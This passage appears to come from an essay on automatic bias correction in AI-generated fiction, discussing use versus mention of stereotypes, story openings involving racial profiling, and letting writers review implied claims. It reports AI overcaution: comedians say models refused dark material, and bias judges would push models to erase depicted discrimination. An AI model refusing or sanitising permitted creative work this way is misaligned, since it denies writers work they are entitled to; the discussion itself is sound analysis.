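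Yi and colleagues attribute this weakness to safety training, but they compared kinds of character, so they can't rule out that manipulative people are harder to write. Whatever the cause, the weakness matters for stories about prejudice. A man who smiles, takes over the steering wheel and tells his wife to relax is a more believable sexist than one who shouts insults in a car park, and he may teach readers more about how sexism works. If a model can write only the second kind of character, it will portray implicit prejudice as explicit.

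Stories that criticise prejudice are the hardest case for any automatic correction, because they have to show the prejudice first. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. Someone who writes "women can't park" uses the phrase to make a claim, while someone who writes "I deleted the comment that women can't park" only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that programs that miss this distinction remove text that quotes prejudice in order to oppose it. Fiction can mention a stereotype without quotation marks or any other signal. The parking scene could keep its first half unchanged and still imply that the man was wrong about the woman, if she lets him finish waving his arms and then explains that she was waiting for him to get out of the way.

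Several of Raheem's openings raise this problem. In one, a young Black man in a hoodie walks into an expensive shop, and the model has to write what the security guard immediately does. In another, airline passengers notice a bearded man reading Arabic. If the guard follows the young man around the shop, the sentence may be the start of a story about racism, told from the victim's side. A judge that scores such sentences as biased will push the model to write that the guard smiles and the passengers return to their magazines, so the system would keep removing discrimination even when a writer wanted to describe it.

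The alternative is to show a writer the implied claim and let them decide what to do. The *PowerTransformer* researchers suggested a similar use for their program, which they said could help authors revise drafts. This approach would also suit some of the comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), who complained that models refused dark or offensive material. One argued that outside moderation was unnecessary because "a writer is going to moderate themselves". But the approach only works if a writer reads the draft first. A parent who requests a bedtime story and reads it aloud straight away sees each sentence at about the same time as the child hears it.
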